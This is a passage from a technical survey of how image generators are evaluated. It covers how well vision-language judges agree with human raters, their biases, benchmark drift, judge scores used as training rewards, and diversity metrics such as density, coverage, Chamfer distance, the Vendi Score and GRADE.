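3. For each group of images, give more weight to the wordings that predicted those choices well. A penalty keeps the weights from concentrating on one wording without good evidence.
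4. For a new image, calculate how similar it is to each group, and average the judge's probabilities using the corresponding weights.

Suppose the photographer wording gives the left image a 0.9 probability of being better, and the designer wording gives it 0.6. If the weights for these wordings are 0.8 and 0.2 in the photograph group, and 0.3 and 0.7 in the drawing group, the weighted probabilities are 0.84 for photographs and 0.69 for drawings. An image that belongs 75% to the photograph group and 25% to the drawing group gets 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.69, or about 0.80.

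Slyman and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and tested the method on 14,400 pairs from the HPSv2 dataset. The table gives the results with ten wordings and 20 labelled pairs.

| Method | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, chosen at random | 0.260 | 66.7% |
| The wording with the best accuracy on the labelled pairs | 0.127 | 81.2% |
| Plain average of ten wordings | 0.142 | 80.4% |
| Bayesian ensemble with fixed weights | 0.114 | 81.0% |
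| Bayesian ensemble with weights for each group of images | 0.091 | 82.0% |

Most of the improvement in accuracy comes from choosing a good wording instead of a random one. Twenty labelled pairs were enough to find a single wording that gave the right answer 81.2% of the time, and the full method added less than a percentage point. The full method has a larger advantage in calibration, but it needs ten requests per pair instead of one. Its results hardly changed between 4 and 64 groups, so fine distinctions between kinds of image seem to matter little.

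The method reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. In a second test, the judge compared pictures of people who differed in traits such as age or gender but fitted the same caption, such as an occupation, equally well. An unbiased judge would have no preference, so its confidence should be about 50%. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 84% with a random wording and 70% with the full method. The plain average of ten wordings did better on this test, at 66%.

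## How well vision-language judges agree with people

VLM judges' agreement with people depends heavily on the question. They now agree closely with people on whether an image meets a specific requirement, and they rank generators in nearly the same order. They agree less with people when judging visual defects or comparing images of similar quality.

### GPT-4V in 2023

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks*, ran an early test on 70 pairs of generated images, 50 of them from prompts real users wrote. GPT-4V either compared the two images or scored each one separately, with up to 40 points for relevance to the prompt, 30 for visual clarity (sharpness and freedom from defects) and 30 for the accuracy of the objects.

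GPT-4V reached the same verdict as people on 52.9% of pairs when it compared them directly, and on 51.4% when it scored them separately. Random guessing would match people on 33%, because a tie was a third possible verdict. With only 70 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 12 points, and the two formats' results differ by a single pair. GPT-4V gave the same verdict in both formats on only 41.4% of pairs. The pairs were hard to judge, and some took a human expert several minutes. GPT-4V agreed with people 95% of the time on the easier task of telling correct captions of photographs from captions with planted errors.

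GPT-4V agreed with people much more closely on relevance than on visual clarity. Its relevance scores had a Pearson correlation with human scores of 0.53 for the better images and 0.65 for the worse ones. For visual clarity, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.32, and GPT-4V tended to score higher than people did. For example, it gave a picture of a cat and two dogs 30 out of 30, while people gave it 25 because two of the animals' faces were unclear.

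These results are history, since OpenAI has replaced GPT-4V several times. Leniency on defects has lasted longer than the low overall agreement.

### Overall quality and anatomy

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025), more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images from 14 open generators. They rated overall quality and six attributes on a five-step scale, and several VLMs did the same. GPT-4o's overall ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.46 with the human ratings, slightly below the 0.50 of PickScore, a much smaller preference model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.41 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.36.

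PickScore's lead is too small to mean much, and GPT-4o was slightly ahead on Cohen's kappa (0.18 against 0.16). Only one person rated each pair, so it isn't known how closely two people would have agreed on the same images. The VLMs also date from 2024. Still, a general-purpose model was no better at this task than a small network trained only to predict preferences.

GPT-4o agreed with people most on whether the requested objects were present (0.50), and less on anatomy (0.40) and artifacts (0.35). People's overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of objects, while Claude's overall ratings correlated strongly with object presence. A judge that rates images as Claude does could agree with people on many pairs but still prefer a badly drawn image that contains everything the prompt asked for.

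Parthasarathy and colleagues then tested anatomy separately. They rendered 50,000 figures from a 3D model of the human body, half with normal joint positions and half with distorted ones, and asked whether each figure was anatomically correct. A person was right 78.2% of the time, GPT-4o 51.6% and Claude 52.0%. Guessing would give 50%. A model trained on such figures reached only 57.6%.

The judges often rejected valid but energetic poses, such as kicking a ball, so leniency doesn't explain this failure. When the researchers asked for joint angles before the verdict, the models gave reasonable angles, but accuracy stayed between 46% and 54%. Apparently, the models could describe a pose but not tell whether a body could hold it. The test used rendered figures, which differ from generated images, so these percentages may not apply to extra fingers or fused limbs.

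### Defects in ImagenWorld

A newer judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better overall but had the same weakness. *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) tested it on images from 14 generators. The tasks ranged from simple prompts to edits based on several reference pictures, and the subjects included screenshots and infographics. Three annotators rated each image from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and Gemini scored the same criteria using instructions modelled on VIEScore.

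To see how much agreement was possible, the researchers compared each annotator's scores with the average of the other two annotators' scores. They then compared Gemini's scores with the same averages. The first two columns of figures are Spearman correlations. The last is Gemini's average score minus people's average score, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Criterion | One person with the others | Gemini with people | Gemini's bias |
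|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.07 |
| Visual appeal | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Logical consistency | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Freedom from defects | 0.64 | 0.59 | +0.06 |
| Overall | 0.68 | 0.72 | −0.02 |

Gemini's ratings correlated more closely with the average human rating than a single person's did on every criterion except defects. This doesn't make Gemini a better judge than people, because one person's ratings include individual taste and lapses of attention, which reduce their correlation with everyone else's.

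Defects are also the only criterion on which Gemini scored images too high, by about a quarter of a point on the original five-point scale. It deducted too little for unreadable text, glitches along object edges and misaligned layouts. The overall score doesn't show this because Gemini scored the other three criteria too low, and the errors nearly cancel. A generator that follows prompts well but garbles its lettering would therefore get a higher score from Gemini than from people.

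### Separate requirements

Agreement looks higher when the judge answers yes or no to one requirement at a time. *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) breaks prompts into requirements such as an object's colour, an action or the wording of a sign. For a later version of the paper, five annotators checked 1,200 requirements, each against one image, using images from ten generators. Their majority vote served as the correct answer.

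| Judge | Same verdict as people | Kappa | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 87% | 0.56 | 68 | 88 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 0.53 | 73 | 95 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76% | 0.21 | 128 | 160 | 0.90 |

By comparison, a single annotator matched the majority of the other four in 94.8% of cases, with a kappa of 0.78.

The raw percentages overstate how well the judges agree with people. The generators' scores imply that people accepted 992 of the 1,200 requirements, so a program that accepted every requirement would match them 82.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat that by only about three percentage points, and Qwen2.5-VL fell below it. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, shows a much wider gap between the judges and people.

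Gemini wrongly rejected more requirements than it wrongly accepted, which Wang and colleagues describe as a moderately conservative tendency. But it had fewer chances to wrongly accept one, because people rejected only 208 requirements. Gemini accepted 73 of those (35%), and rejected about 10% of the requirements that people accepted.

More than half of Gemini's 168 disagreements with people involved either several conditions at once (28.6%) or positions, relationships and actions (24.4%). Borderline visual evidence, such as a partly visible or unclear feature, accounted for another 21.4%. Lettering accounted for 13.1% and subjective or vague requirements for 12.5%.

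The judges agreed with people much better on the ranking of generators than on individual verdicts. Gemini and people ranked the same three generators highest, in the same order. Their largest difference was over FLUX.2 dev, which people ranked fourth and Gemini ranked sixth. Even Qwen2.5-VL's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with people's, although the kappa for its individual verdicts was 0.21. A high correlation between rankings is therefore weak evidence that a judge's individual verdicts are right.

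The generators were fairly easy to rank because people's acceptance rates ranged widely, from 60.8% for SDXL, an older model, to 94.2% for the best one. But the top two were only two requirements apart out of 120, so even the human order there could change with another sample. When Wang and colleagues took random samples of 100 to 200 requirements, the human ranking from the sample correlated with the full human ranking at only 0.59 to 0.73 on average. It took 600 to 800 requirements to reach 0.90.

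Wang and colleagues also trained an open evaluator on about 300,000 of Gemini's judgements, so that others could run the benchmark without paying for Gemini. The evaluator agreed with people on 83% of requirements, with a kappa of 0.57 and a ranking correlation of 0.92. These figures imply that it rejected about a third of the requirements, roughly twice the share that people rejected, so its absolute scores would be much too low even though its ranking is nearly right.

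### Giving the judge evidence to check

Some requirements are concrete but still hard to verify by looking. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, wrote 801 prompts with strict constraints, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass needle that points towards the setting sun. Instead of asking Gemini 2.5 Flash directly whether the image meets a constraint, their method breaks the question into smaller tasks:

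1. Locate the relevant parts of the image and mark them, for example with a box around each die or a line along the compass needle.
2. Ask Gemini whether each mark is in the right place, and try again if it isn't.
3. Pass the results to a fixed program, which counts the boxes, adds up the dice or checks whether the line meets the sun.

On 117 questions that needed this kind of evidence, Gemini agreed with people 68.4% of the time when asked directly and 91.5% with the marks. Across all 365 questions in the human study, its verdict matched the majority of three people on 348, or 95.3%. Agreement was similar on hard questions (95.7%) and easy ones (94.7%).

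The method leaves out any task for which it can't find reliable evidence after several attempts, perhaps because objects overlap or are too small. Weaker generators lose more tasks this way. The failure rate and the benchmark's strict score had a Spearman correlation of −0.92 across the tested systems. If the excluded images tend to be bad ones, the weaker generators' scores are too high.

*Whose Values Are Generated?* uses VLMs to look for signs of cultural values in images, such as a teacher who listens to a pupil as an equal. Three VLMs propose visible evidence for a value, three check it, and a majority decides. On 60 images, the decisions matched people's 84.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. The annotators agreed with each other to a similar degree, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62. However, people had reviewed the same list of proposed evidence as the models, and agreement was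 lower with human reviews based on a different list. Some of the agreement therefore depends on which evidence the models proposed.

### Three judges on visual puzzles

Leniency also appears in newer models. In *GenPuzzle*, Zhao, Song and Wang (2026) asked three generators to solve mazes, Sudoku, matchstick puzzles and similar problems by drawing the solution on the picture. They scored the results by hand and compared their scores with those of three VLM judges. The errors below are in points out of 100, averaged over 36 results, one for each generator on each of 12 kinds of puzzle.

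| Judge | Average size of error | Average bias | Pearson correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | +2.8 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.4 | +3.5 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-VL | 23.6 | +19.0 | 0.44 |

All three judges rated the images too generously. They had a correct solution to compare with each image, so they didn't need to solve the puzzle, but they still had to detect when a path crossed a wall or the generator had altered part of the original puzzle.

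Gemini scored all three generators about three points higher than people did, but ranked them in the same order. It gave them 40.6, 32.4 and 29.4 points overall, while people gave them 37.5, 29.7 and 26.5, so the gaps between generators were also nearly the same. Qwen3-VL had a large bias and its scores correlated poorly with people's, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct them. Zhao and colleagues chose Gemini for the benchmark based on this comparison, but they still send ambiguous images to people.

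### Why agreement varies so much

Vision-language judges disagree with people partly because people disagree with one another. In UniGenBench++, annotators agreed with one another on 94% of verdicts about style, and Gemini matched their majority on 90%. For logical reasoning, the figures were 86% and 80%. Across the ten categories, the correlation between human agreement and Gemini's accuracy was 0.97. Vague questions leave more room for disagreement, both among people and between people and the judge.

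In ImagenWorld, Gemini agreed with people less closely about defects than about the match to the prompt, even though people agreed with one another nearly as well about defects (0.64) as about the match (0.67). Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that the judges' training is the cause. The vision networks in many VLMs learned from image captions, which name the objects in a picture but rarely mention details such as an elbow bending the wrong way. Their experiments fit this explanation but don't test it directly. Defects can also be small, and a request to find anything wrong doesn't specify what to look for, as a question about a red car does.

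Agreement also falls when images are close in quality. In ImagenWorld's text-to-image task, the Spearman correlation between Gemini and people was 0.79 for images from SDXL but only 0.39 for images from GPT-Image-1, the strongest generator. Human scores varied less for GPT-Image-1 (mean 0.91, standard deviation 0.10) than for SDXL (mean 0.64, standard deviation 0.25). When almost every image is good, their ranking depends on small differences in taste or attention. Annotators also agreed less with each other about GPT-Image-1, with an alpha of 0.52 compared with 0.75 for SDXL.

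Comparing two similar images is hard for people as well. In the GPT-4V test by Zhang and colleagues, an expert needed several minutes to compare some pairs. A judge that always picks a winner will look decisive on such pairs, even though people may not agree on which image is better.

Vision-language judges agree with people more closely on rankings of generators than on single images, because averaging cancels errors that affect all generators about equally. It doesn't cancel leniency toward a type of defect that one generator produces more often than the others. Agreement is therefore likely to be lowest when a developer compares two strong generators that differ mainly in small flaws.

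### Judges that ignore part of the evidence

A judge can also give a reasonable score without properly using the image. Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested 26 models for this problem in *MM-JudgeBias*. The models scored text answers to questions about pictures, so the results apply only indirectly to generated images.

The researchers first had a judge score a normal question, picture and answer from 1 to 10. They then removed or replaced something essential and measured how far the score fell, as a share of the largest possible fall. A judge that gives 9 to the original and 7 without the picture gets (9 − 7) / (9 − 1), or 0.25. A careful judge should come close to 1, because nobody can check an answer about a picture without seeing it.

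| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | No question and black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The figures for Claude and the other models come from versions that reason before they answer. GPT-5.1 lowered its scores only slightly even when both the question and the picture were missing, so a fluent answer was often enough for a high score. The judges did much better when the researchers swapped in an unrelated question, averaging 0.98. They noticed contradictions between two pieces of text far more reliably than contradictions between text and a picture.

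To check whether the low scores arose because the judges had no way to refuse, Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three judges and let them answer "not applicable". The judges used this option for between 7% and 26% of the samples, and overall reliability on the remaining samples changed little. Instructions to inspect each input separately helped more, raising the overall reliability score of a small Qwen3-VL model from 0.66 to 0.73 and that of GPT-5 mini from 0.61 to 0.65.

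A vision-language model judging a generated image may rely on the prompt and a general impression of the picture without checking the details. Separate questions and marked evidence reduce this risk by directing the judge to particular parts of the image.

Lee and colleagues found two more biases also seen in judges of text. Judges gave higher scores to longer answers with the same content, and they tended to favour their own answers over other models'. Length has no obvious equivalent in a picture, but a company's judge might favour images from that company's generators.

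The UniGenBench++ figures show no sign that Gemini favours Google's generators. Two of the ten generators, Nano Banana Pro and Imagen 4.0 Ultra, come from Google, as does Gemini. Out of 120 requirements, Gemini accepted two fewer than people did for Nano Banana Pro and one fewer for Imagen 4.0 Ultra, compared with an average of 2.4 fewer for the other eight generators. The difference is less than one requirement per generator, which is too small to suggest a preference. The comparison covers only one judge and two Google generators, so it can't rule out favouritism elsewhere.

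### Benchmark drift

A judge that once agreed well with people can become misleading as generators improve. GenEval, a popular benchmark from 2023, uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. Hu and colleagues note that GenEval scores have risen from 0.61 when the benchmark appeared to about 0.90 for recent generators. Kamath and colleagues, who created GenEval 2, argue that the old detector now marks many correct images as wrong, a problem they call benchmark drift.

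A detector with fixed error rates can score generators less accurately as they improve. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of correct images and wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect ones. A generator that is right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%, which is close to the truth because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. A generator that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, because it produces too few incorrect images for wrong acceptances to offset the wrong rejections. Even a perfect generator would score only 90%, and an apparent difference between two generators near that level might come from the detector's errors.

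In practice, the drift can be worse, because newer generators also make different kinds of images. A detector that worked well on the simple pictures of 2023 may make more mistakes on unusual styles or crowded scenes.

GenEval 2 replaces the detector with a VLM and uses more complex prompts. A newer judge helps only for a while, though, and more complex prompts can also be harder to judge. In UniGenBench++, logical reasoning is among the generators' weakest areas and is also where Gemini agrees least with people. GenOlympiad's direct questions had the same problem until the researchers added marks to the images.

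UniGenBench++ is also becoming too easy. The ten strongest generators in its analysis passed 46% of the requirements on every attempt, so those requirements no longer help to rank them. Wang and colleagues created a harder subset from the requirements that weaker generators often failed. The ten generators' average score fell from 86.1 to 74.7 on this subset and their scores spread further apart, but their ranking stayed almost the same (a Spearman correlation of 0.94).

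### Judges as training targets

Developers also use VLM judges' scores as rewards when they fine-tune image generators with reinforcement learning. The score can then rise because of changes in the images that people don't care about, as can happen when FID is the training loss.

A judge's mistakes matter more when its scores are used to train a generator than when they are used to rank generators. In UniGenBench++, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about a third of the failures that people noticed. A ranking can still be correct despite such mistakes because they affect every generator. But training pushes a generator toward any image that scores high, including images that do so only because the judge missed something. Leniency on defects is a particular risk because fixing a flaw that the judge doesn't penalize won't raise the generator's score.

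The usual precaution is to test the trained generator with a judge from a different model family than the one used in training, as Li, Chen and colleagues did in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*. If only the training judge's scores improve, the generator has probably learned that judge's preferences. If both judges' scores improve, the improvement is more likely to be real, provided that the judges don't make the same mistakes.

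GenOlympiad's figures suggest that judges from different companies share mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed with people on 17 of the 365 questions, but with GPT-5.6 on only 12. Each question had only two possible outcomes, so GPT-5.6 must have matched Gemini's answers rather than people's on at least 5 of the 17. If two judges made mistakes independently, each at Gemini's rate of 4.7%, they would share fewer than one on average. GPT-4.1 also disagreed with Gemini on 12 questions, so it must also have shared at least 5 of Gemini's mistakes.

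Some of this overlap may come from the benchmark, because all three judges used the same questions and scoring program, and people may have been wrong in a few cases. Still, a second VLM from a different company is a less independent check than it may seem. Human comparisons of images from before and after training are a stronger check, especially if the annotators look for defects that VLM judges tend to miss.

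## Measuring diversity

A judge that scores each image separately can't measure diversity, and averaging its scores doesn't help. Suppose one generator draws only red apples and another only green ones, always in the same pose. A set with half its images from each generator is more varied than either generator's own output. But its average score is the midpoint of the two generators' averages, so it can't exceed the higher one. A generator can get the highest possible average by repeating the one image that the judge scores highest.

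Measuring diversity matters most when a developer trains a generator on evaluation scores. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the reward that depends on the whole group of images generated for a prompt. At the same reward, the images were up to 29% more diverse than those from a standard method.

Diversity can be measured by how well a set of generated images covers a reference set or by how much the images for a single prompt vary, and the results can differ. A model that draws the same red apple for every "an apple" prompt and the same lemon for every "a lemon" prompt may cover many kinds of photograph, but its images for each prompt don't vary.

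### Precision and recall

Precision and recall separate fidelity from coverage, which FID combines. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed the usual version in 2019. As Vashist and colleagues describe it, the calculation has three steps:

1. Draw a ball around the features of every real image. Its radius is the distance to that image's k-th nearest neighbour among the other real images, where k is a small number such as 3.
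2. Count the generated images that fall inside at least one ball. Their share is the precision.
3. Draw balls around the generated images in the same way. The share of real images that fall inside at least one of them is the recall.

Suppose there is only one feature, k is 1, and four real images have the values 1, 2, 3 and 10. The balls around the first three images have a radius of 1. The image at 10 is far from the others, so its ball has a radius of 7 and stretches from 3 to 17. A generator produces images at 2.5, 5 and 16. All three fall inside a ball, so precision is 1, although the image at 16 is far from any real one. The balls around the generated images also contain all four real images, so recall is 1 too.

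Because isolated images have such large balls, an unusual photograph can make poor generated images nearby count as realistic, and a malformed generated image can make distant photographs count as covered.

### Density and coverage

Naeem and colleagues revised the method in 2020. Their density score is the average number of balls around real images that contain each generated image, divided by k. Their coverage score is the share of those balls that contain at least one generated image. Neither score uses balls around generated images, so malformed outliers can't raise coverage by having large balls. In the example, density is 4/3, or 1.33. Coverage is 0.75, because no generated image falls in the ball around 1.

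A perfect generator doesn't necessarily have a coverage score of 1. Suppose the real and generated sets are equally large and come from the same distribution. Moving outwards from a real image, each new neighbour is equally likely to be real or generated. The ball contains no generated image only if the k nearest neighbours are all real, so:

expected coverage = 1 − (1/2)^k

This gives 0.50 for k = 1, 0.875 for k = 3 and 0.97 for k = 5. Vashist and colleagues measured 0.50, 0.88 and 0.97 for iMF-XL/2, a one-step ImageNet generator, using Inception features. By this score, the generator covered the photographs as well as a second set of photographs would. But its recall with k = 1 was 0.44, lower than the 0.52 measured for real photographs in a separate test.

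Vashist and colleagues object that all these scores depend heavily on k. Precision for the same generator rose from 0.52 with k = 1 to 0.78 with k = 3 and 0.99 with k = 50. Results from papers that chose different values of k are therefore not comparable.

### The two pentagons

Vashist and colleagues built two small sets of points on a plane to show that ball-based scores can fail completely. The five "real" points are the corners of a regular pentagon, each 1 unit from the centre. The six "generated" points are the centre itself and the corners of a second pentagon, about 12% larger and rotated so that its corners point between those of the first.

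No generated point coincides with a real one. Neighbouring corners of the real pentagon are 1.18 apart, so with k = 1 the ball around each real point has a radius of 1.18. All five balls contain the generated point at the centre, and each outer generated point lies in two balls. Precision and coverage are therefore both 1, and density is (5 + 5 × 2) / 6, or 2.5. The balls around the generated points have a radius of 1.12 and contain every real point, so recall is also 1. The second pentagon is sized to give both sets the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance is 0.

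The example uses only eleven carefully placed points, so it proves that these scores can be wrong but doesn't show that they often are. Tests on photographs give a better idea of how much the problem matters.

### Noise, copies and missing classes

In one test, Vashist and colleagues took 5,000 photographs from LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned web images. They converted each photograph into the compressed code that Stable Diffusion uses, added noise to the code and converted it back. They then compared the damaged images with the originals using DINOv2 features. At the strongest setting, the damage was visible, but precision and recall were still 1.00 and coverage was 0.99.

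Damage is unusually hard for the ball-based scores to detect in this test, because every damaged image is a copy of a reference photograph and so starts at the centre of a ball, whereas a generator's images normally don't. The scores were slightly more sensitive on ImageNet photographs with Inception features, where the strongest noise lowered precision from 1.00 to 0.96 and density from 1.13 to 0.93.

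Another set of tests used only real photographs, so fidelity was not in question. The researchers compared 50,000 ImageNet photographs with 10,000 others and varied the selection. The last column gives their own measure, Chamfer-Coverage, for which lower is better.

| Selection of 50,000 photographs | FID | Recall (k = 3) | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 classes equally | 0.76 | 0.71 | 10.09 |
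| 90% of photographs from 100 classes | 26.64 | 0.74 | 11.14 |
| 10,000 photographs, five copies of each | 3.47 | 0.00 | 10.53 |
| Only 100 classes | 35.46 | 0.36 | 12.99 |

Recall fell when classes were missing but rose slightly when 900 classes became rare, probably because the few remaining photographs of those classes had distant neighbours and therefore large balls. With five copies of each photograph, recall fell to zero even though the set contained ten thousand different photographs. Every image's third-nearest neighbour was an identical copy, which gave its ball a radius of zero.

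### Chamfer distance

Chamfer distance, which comes from the comparison of 3D shapes, avoids balls altogether. Vashist and colleagues calculate two averages:

- Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one.
- Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one.

For the pentagons, these distances are about 0.72 and 0.66, not zero. Both also rose steadily with noise. In the LAION test, Chamfer-Fidelity rose from 31.4 at the weakest setting to 35.0 at the strongest. Because each score is an average over images, a developer can also identify generated images that are far from any photograph and photographs that have no generated image close to them.

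A score above zero doesn't by itself mean there is a difference. Two separate samples of 10,000 real photographs had a Chamfer-Fidelity of 10.59 and a Chamfer-Coverage of 10.57 on Inception features. In another test with the same sample sizes and features, iMF-XL/2 had a Chamfer-Fidelity of 10.50, slightly better than the photographs' score. Typical images tend to be closer to a real image than unusual ones are, so a generator that avoids unusual images can score better.

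DINOv2 features seem to reduce this problem. With those features, 50,000 real photographs had a Chamfer-Coverage of 26.8, while the best generator scored 28.6 even with 100,000 images.

The number of images also affects the score. Chamfer-Coverage for real photographs improved from 10.57 with 10,000 images to 9.56 with 50,000, while recall stayed at about 0.5. Vashist and colleagues consider this an advantage of their measure, because a larger set leaves fewer gaps. But the photographs came from the same distribution each time, so the number of images has to stay fixed when the aim is to evaluate a generator rather than a particular set of images. FID has a similar drawback.

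### Generators with similar FIDs

For their main comparison, Vashist and colleagues scored 100,000 images from each generator. They computed Chamfer distances from DINOv2 features and multiplied the distances by 100. Lower scores are better in every column.

| Generator | FID | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 76.17 | 62.56 |
| DiT-XL/2, 250 steps | 1.92 | 58.00 | 53.91 |
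| IMM, 8 steps | 1.69 | 63.62 | 54.89 |
| JiT-H/16 | 1.65 | 56.58 | 52.65 |
| Drifting-L | 1.24 | 68.96 | 57.05 |
| iMF-XL/2 | 1.48 | 61.67 | 54.47 |
| Priming-L | 0.93 | 60.66 | 54.09 |
| BigGAN | 6.67 | 81.82 | 70.67 |
| IMM, 1 step | 8.11 | 80.50 | 59.99 |

StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 have almost the same FID, but DiT-XL/2 has much better scores on both Chamfer metrics. JiT-H/16 similarly beats 8-step IMM. Drifting-L has a better FID than iMF-XL/2 but worse Chamfer scores. Priming-L's FID is less than half of DiT-XL/2's, but both its Chamfer scores are also worse. The gap in coverage is only 0.18.

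The comparison between BigGAN and one-step IMM is the best evidence for scoring fidelity and coverage separately. The two are close on fidelity, but IMM covers the photographs much better, and its samples look more varied. FID nevertheless favours BigGAN. In each of the other comparisons, one generator is better on both fidelity and coverage, so a single good score would have been enough to rank the pair.

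Much of the disagreement with FID comes from the features rather than the Chamfer formula. FD-DINOv2, which keeps FID's formula, agrees with the Chamfer scores on all these pairs except Priming-L and DiT-XL/2. The human study of 41 generators described earlier also supports DiT-XL/2 over StyleGAN-XL on fidelity, but it did not measure coverage.

In the same comparison, recall is oddly higher for one-step IMM (0.38) than for DiT-XL/2 (0.35). IMM's recall also peaks at two steps (0.45) and falls to 0.44 at eight, while its Chamfer-Coverage improves with every increase in steps. IMM's recall may be high at one and two steps because scattered, poorly formed images have large balls.

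### The Vendi Score

Most prompts have no matching set of photographs, so researchers usually measure variety within a prompt from the generated images alone. The Vendi Score, introduced by Friedman and Dieng in 2022, estimates how many distinct images a set contains. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, calculate it as follows:

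1. For n images, make an n-by-n table K of the similarity between every two images. They use the cosine similarity of the features, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.
2. Divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These add up to 1 and show how the set's variation divides among separate directions.
3. Take the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi Score = exp( −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ )

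If all n images are identical, every entry in K is 1, so K/n has one eigenvalue of 1 and the rest are 0. The entropy is 0, and the score is exp(0) = 1. If the images are completely dissimilar, K has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so all n eigenvalues of K/n are 1/n. The entropy is ln n, and the score is n. A set of eight images with four copies each of two unrelated pictures scores 2.

Real sets fall in between, and the score depends heavily on the network that supplies the features. If every pair in a set of twenty apple images has a similarity of 0.9, the score is about 1.8. If another network gives the same pairs a similarity of 0.5, the score is about 8.1. The score also ignores quality, so twenty images of random noise could count as very diverse.

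A simpler measure is the average distance between images. Passaro and colleagues show that, for features scaled to length 1, the average cosine distance between two independent images equals the trace of the covariance, which is the total variance in FID's second term. This average is less sensitive than the Vendi Score to the number of distinct pictures. The trace is 0.5 for two groups of four identical images and 0.875 for eight unrelated images, while the Vendi Score rises from 2 to 8.

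Developers can use the Vendi Score to find out why a model repeats itself. In *Initialization is Half the Battle*, Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026) generated ten images for each of 1,000 prompts and found less variety when the prompt had a stronger effect on the model's first denoising step (Spearman correlation −0.4).

### GPT-4V as a judge of sets

A VLM judge can assess diversity if it sees several images together. *Stylus* (Luo, Wong and colleagues, 2024) provides an early and now dated example. It presents a system that improves Stable Diffusion 1.5 by automatically choosing adapters, small add-ons that users have trained for particular subjects or styles. The system can choose different adapters for each image, which should make the results more varied.

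For each of 200 prompts, GPT-4V received five images from Stylus and five from the original model. It scored each group from 0 (not diverse) to 2 (very diverse) and had to name a winner. The instructions mentioned different interpretations of the prompt and different main subjects as forms of diversity. For "it's raining cats and dogs", a group with both falling animals and heavy rain should beat a group with only rain. The researchers used a short scale because GPT-4V rarely gave extreme scores on longer ones, and they randomly swapped the groups' positions.

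Excluding ties, GPT-4V rated Stylus's images as more diverse for about 58% of prompts. The trace of the covariance of Inception features was larger for Stylus on about 60%. These similar totals don't show that the two measures agreed on individual prompts. If both had picked a winner for all 200 prompts at these rates, Stylus would have won 116 times on the first measure and 120 on the second, and the measures could have agreed on anywhere from 18% to 98% of prompts. Two independent measures with these win rates would agree on about 52%.

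The sampling error is also large. A result of 58% on 200 prompts has a 95% margin of about 7 points, which gives a range of 51% to 65%. The true margin is wider because ties reduce the number of verdicts. With 100 verdicts, the range would be 48% to 68%, so the result could be due to chance. Luo and colleagues didn't ask people which group was more diverse, so this test can't show whether either measure agrees with human judgment.

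Four people did judge overall preference, comparing 150 images from each system for every combination of two prompt collections and two versions of Stable Diffusion. They generally preferred Stylus by about two to one. For the version that makes realistic images, they preferred Stylus 68% of the time.

GPT-4V separately judged fidelity on 100 prompts, checking for distorted limbs and implausible compositions. It judged each pair in both orders, and inconsistent answers counted as ties. Excluding ties, Stylus won 60% of the comparisons. The paper calls this consistent with the human result, but people chose the image they preferred overall, while GPT-4V judged composition and defects. With 100 verdicts, the margin of error for 60% would be nearly 10 points, and excluding ties makes it larger because fewer verdicts remain. GPT-4V found almost no difference in prompt alignment, and most of its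 verdicts were ties.

Stylus also did better on the other automatic scores. On 10,000 COCO captions at one guidance setting, its FID was 22.05, compared with 23.96 for the original model, and its CLIP score was almost the same (27.25 compared with 27.22).

### Counting attributes with GRADE

Asking for an overall diversity score leaves it to the judge to decide which differences matter. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, use a VLM to answer narrower questions and calculate diversity from the answers:

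1. A language model writes prompts that mention an object without describing it, such as "a cookie in a bakery". It writes three common situations and three unusual ones for each object.
2. It lists questions about features that could vary, such as "What is the shape of the cookie?", together with the possible answers.
3. The image generator makes 100 images per prompt, and GPT-4o answers the questions for each one. The method discards images for which no listed answer fits, often because the object is missing.
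4. The score is the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

A score of 0 means every image got the same answer, and 1 means all possible answers were equally common. If there are four possible shapes, the score is 0.07 when 98% of the cookies are round and 2% are square, and 0.5 when half are round and half are square.

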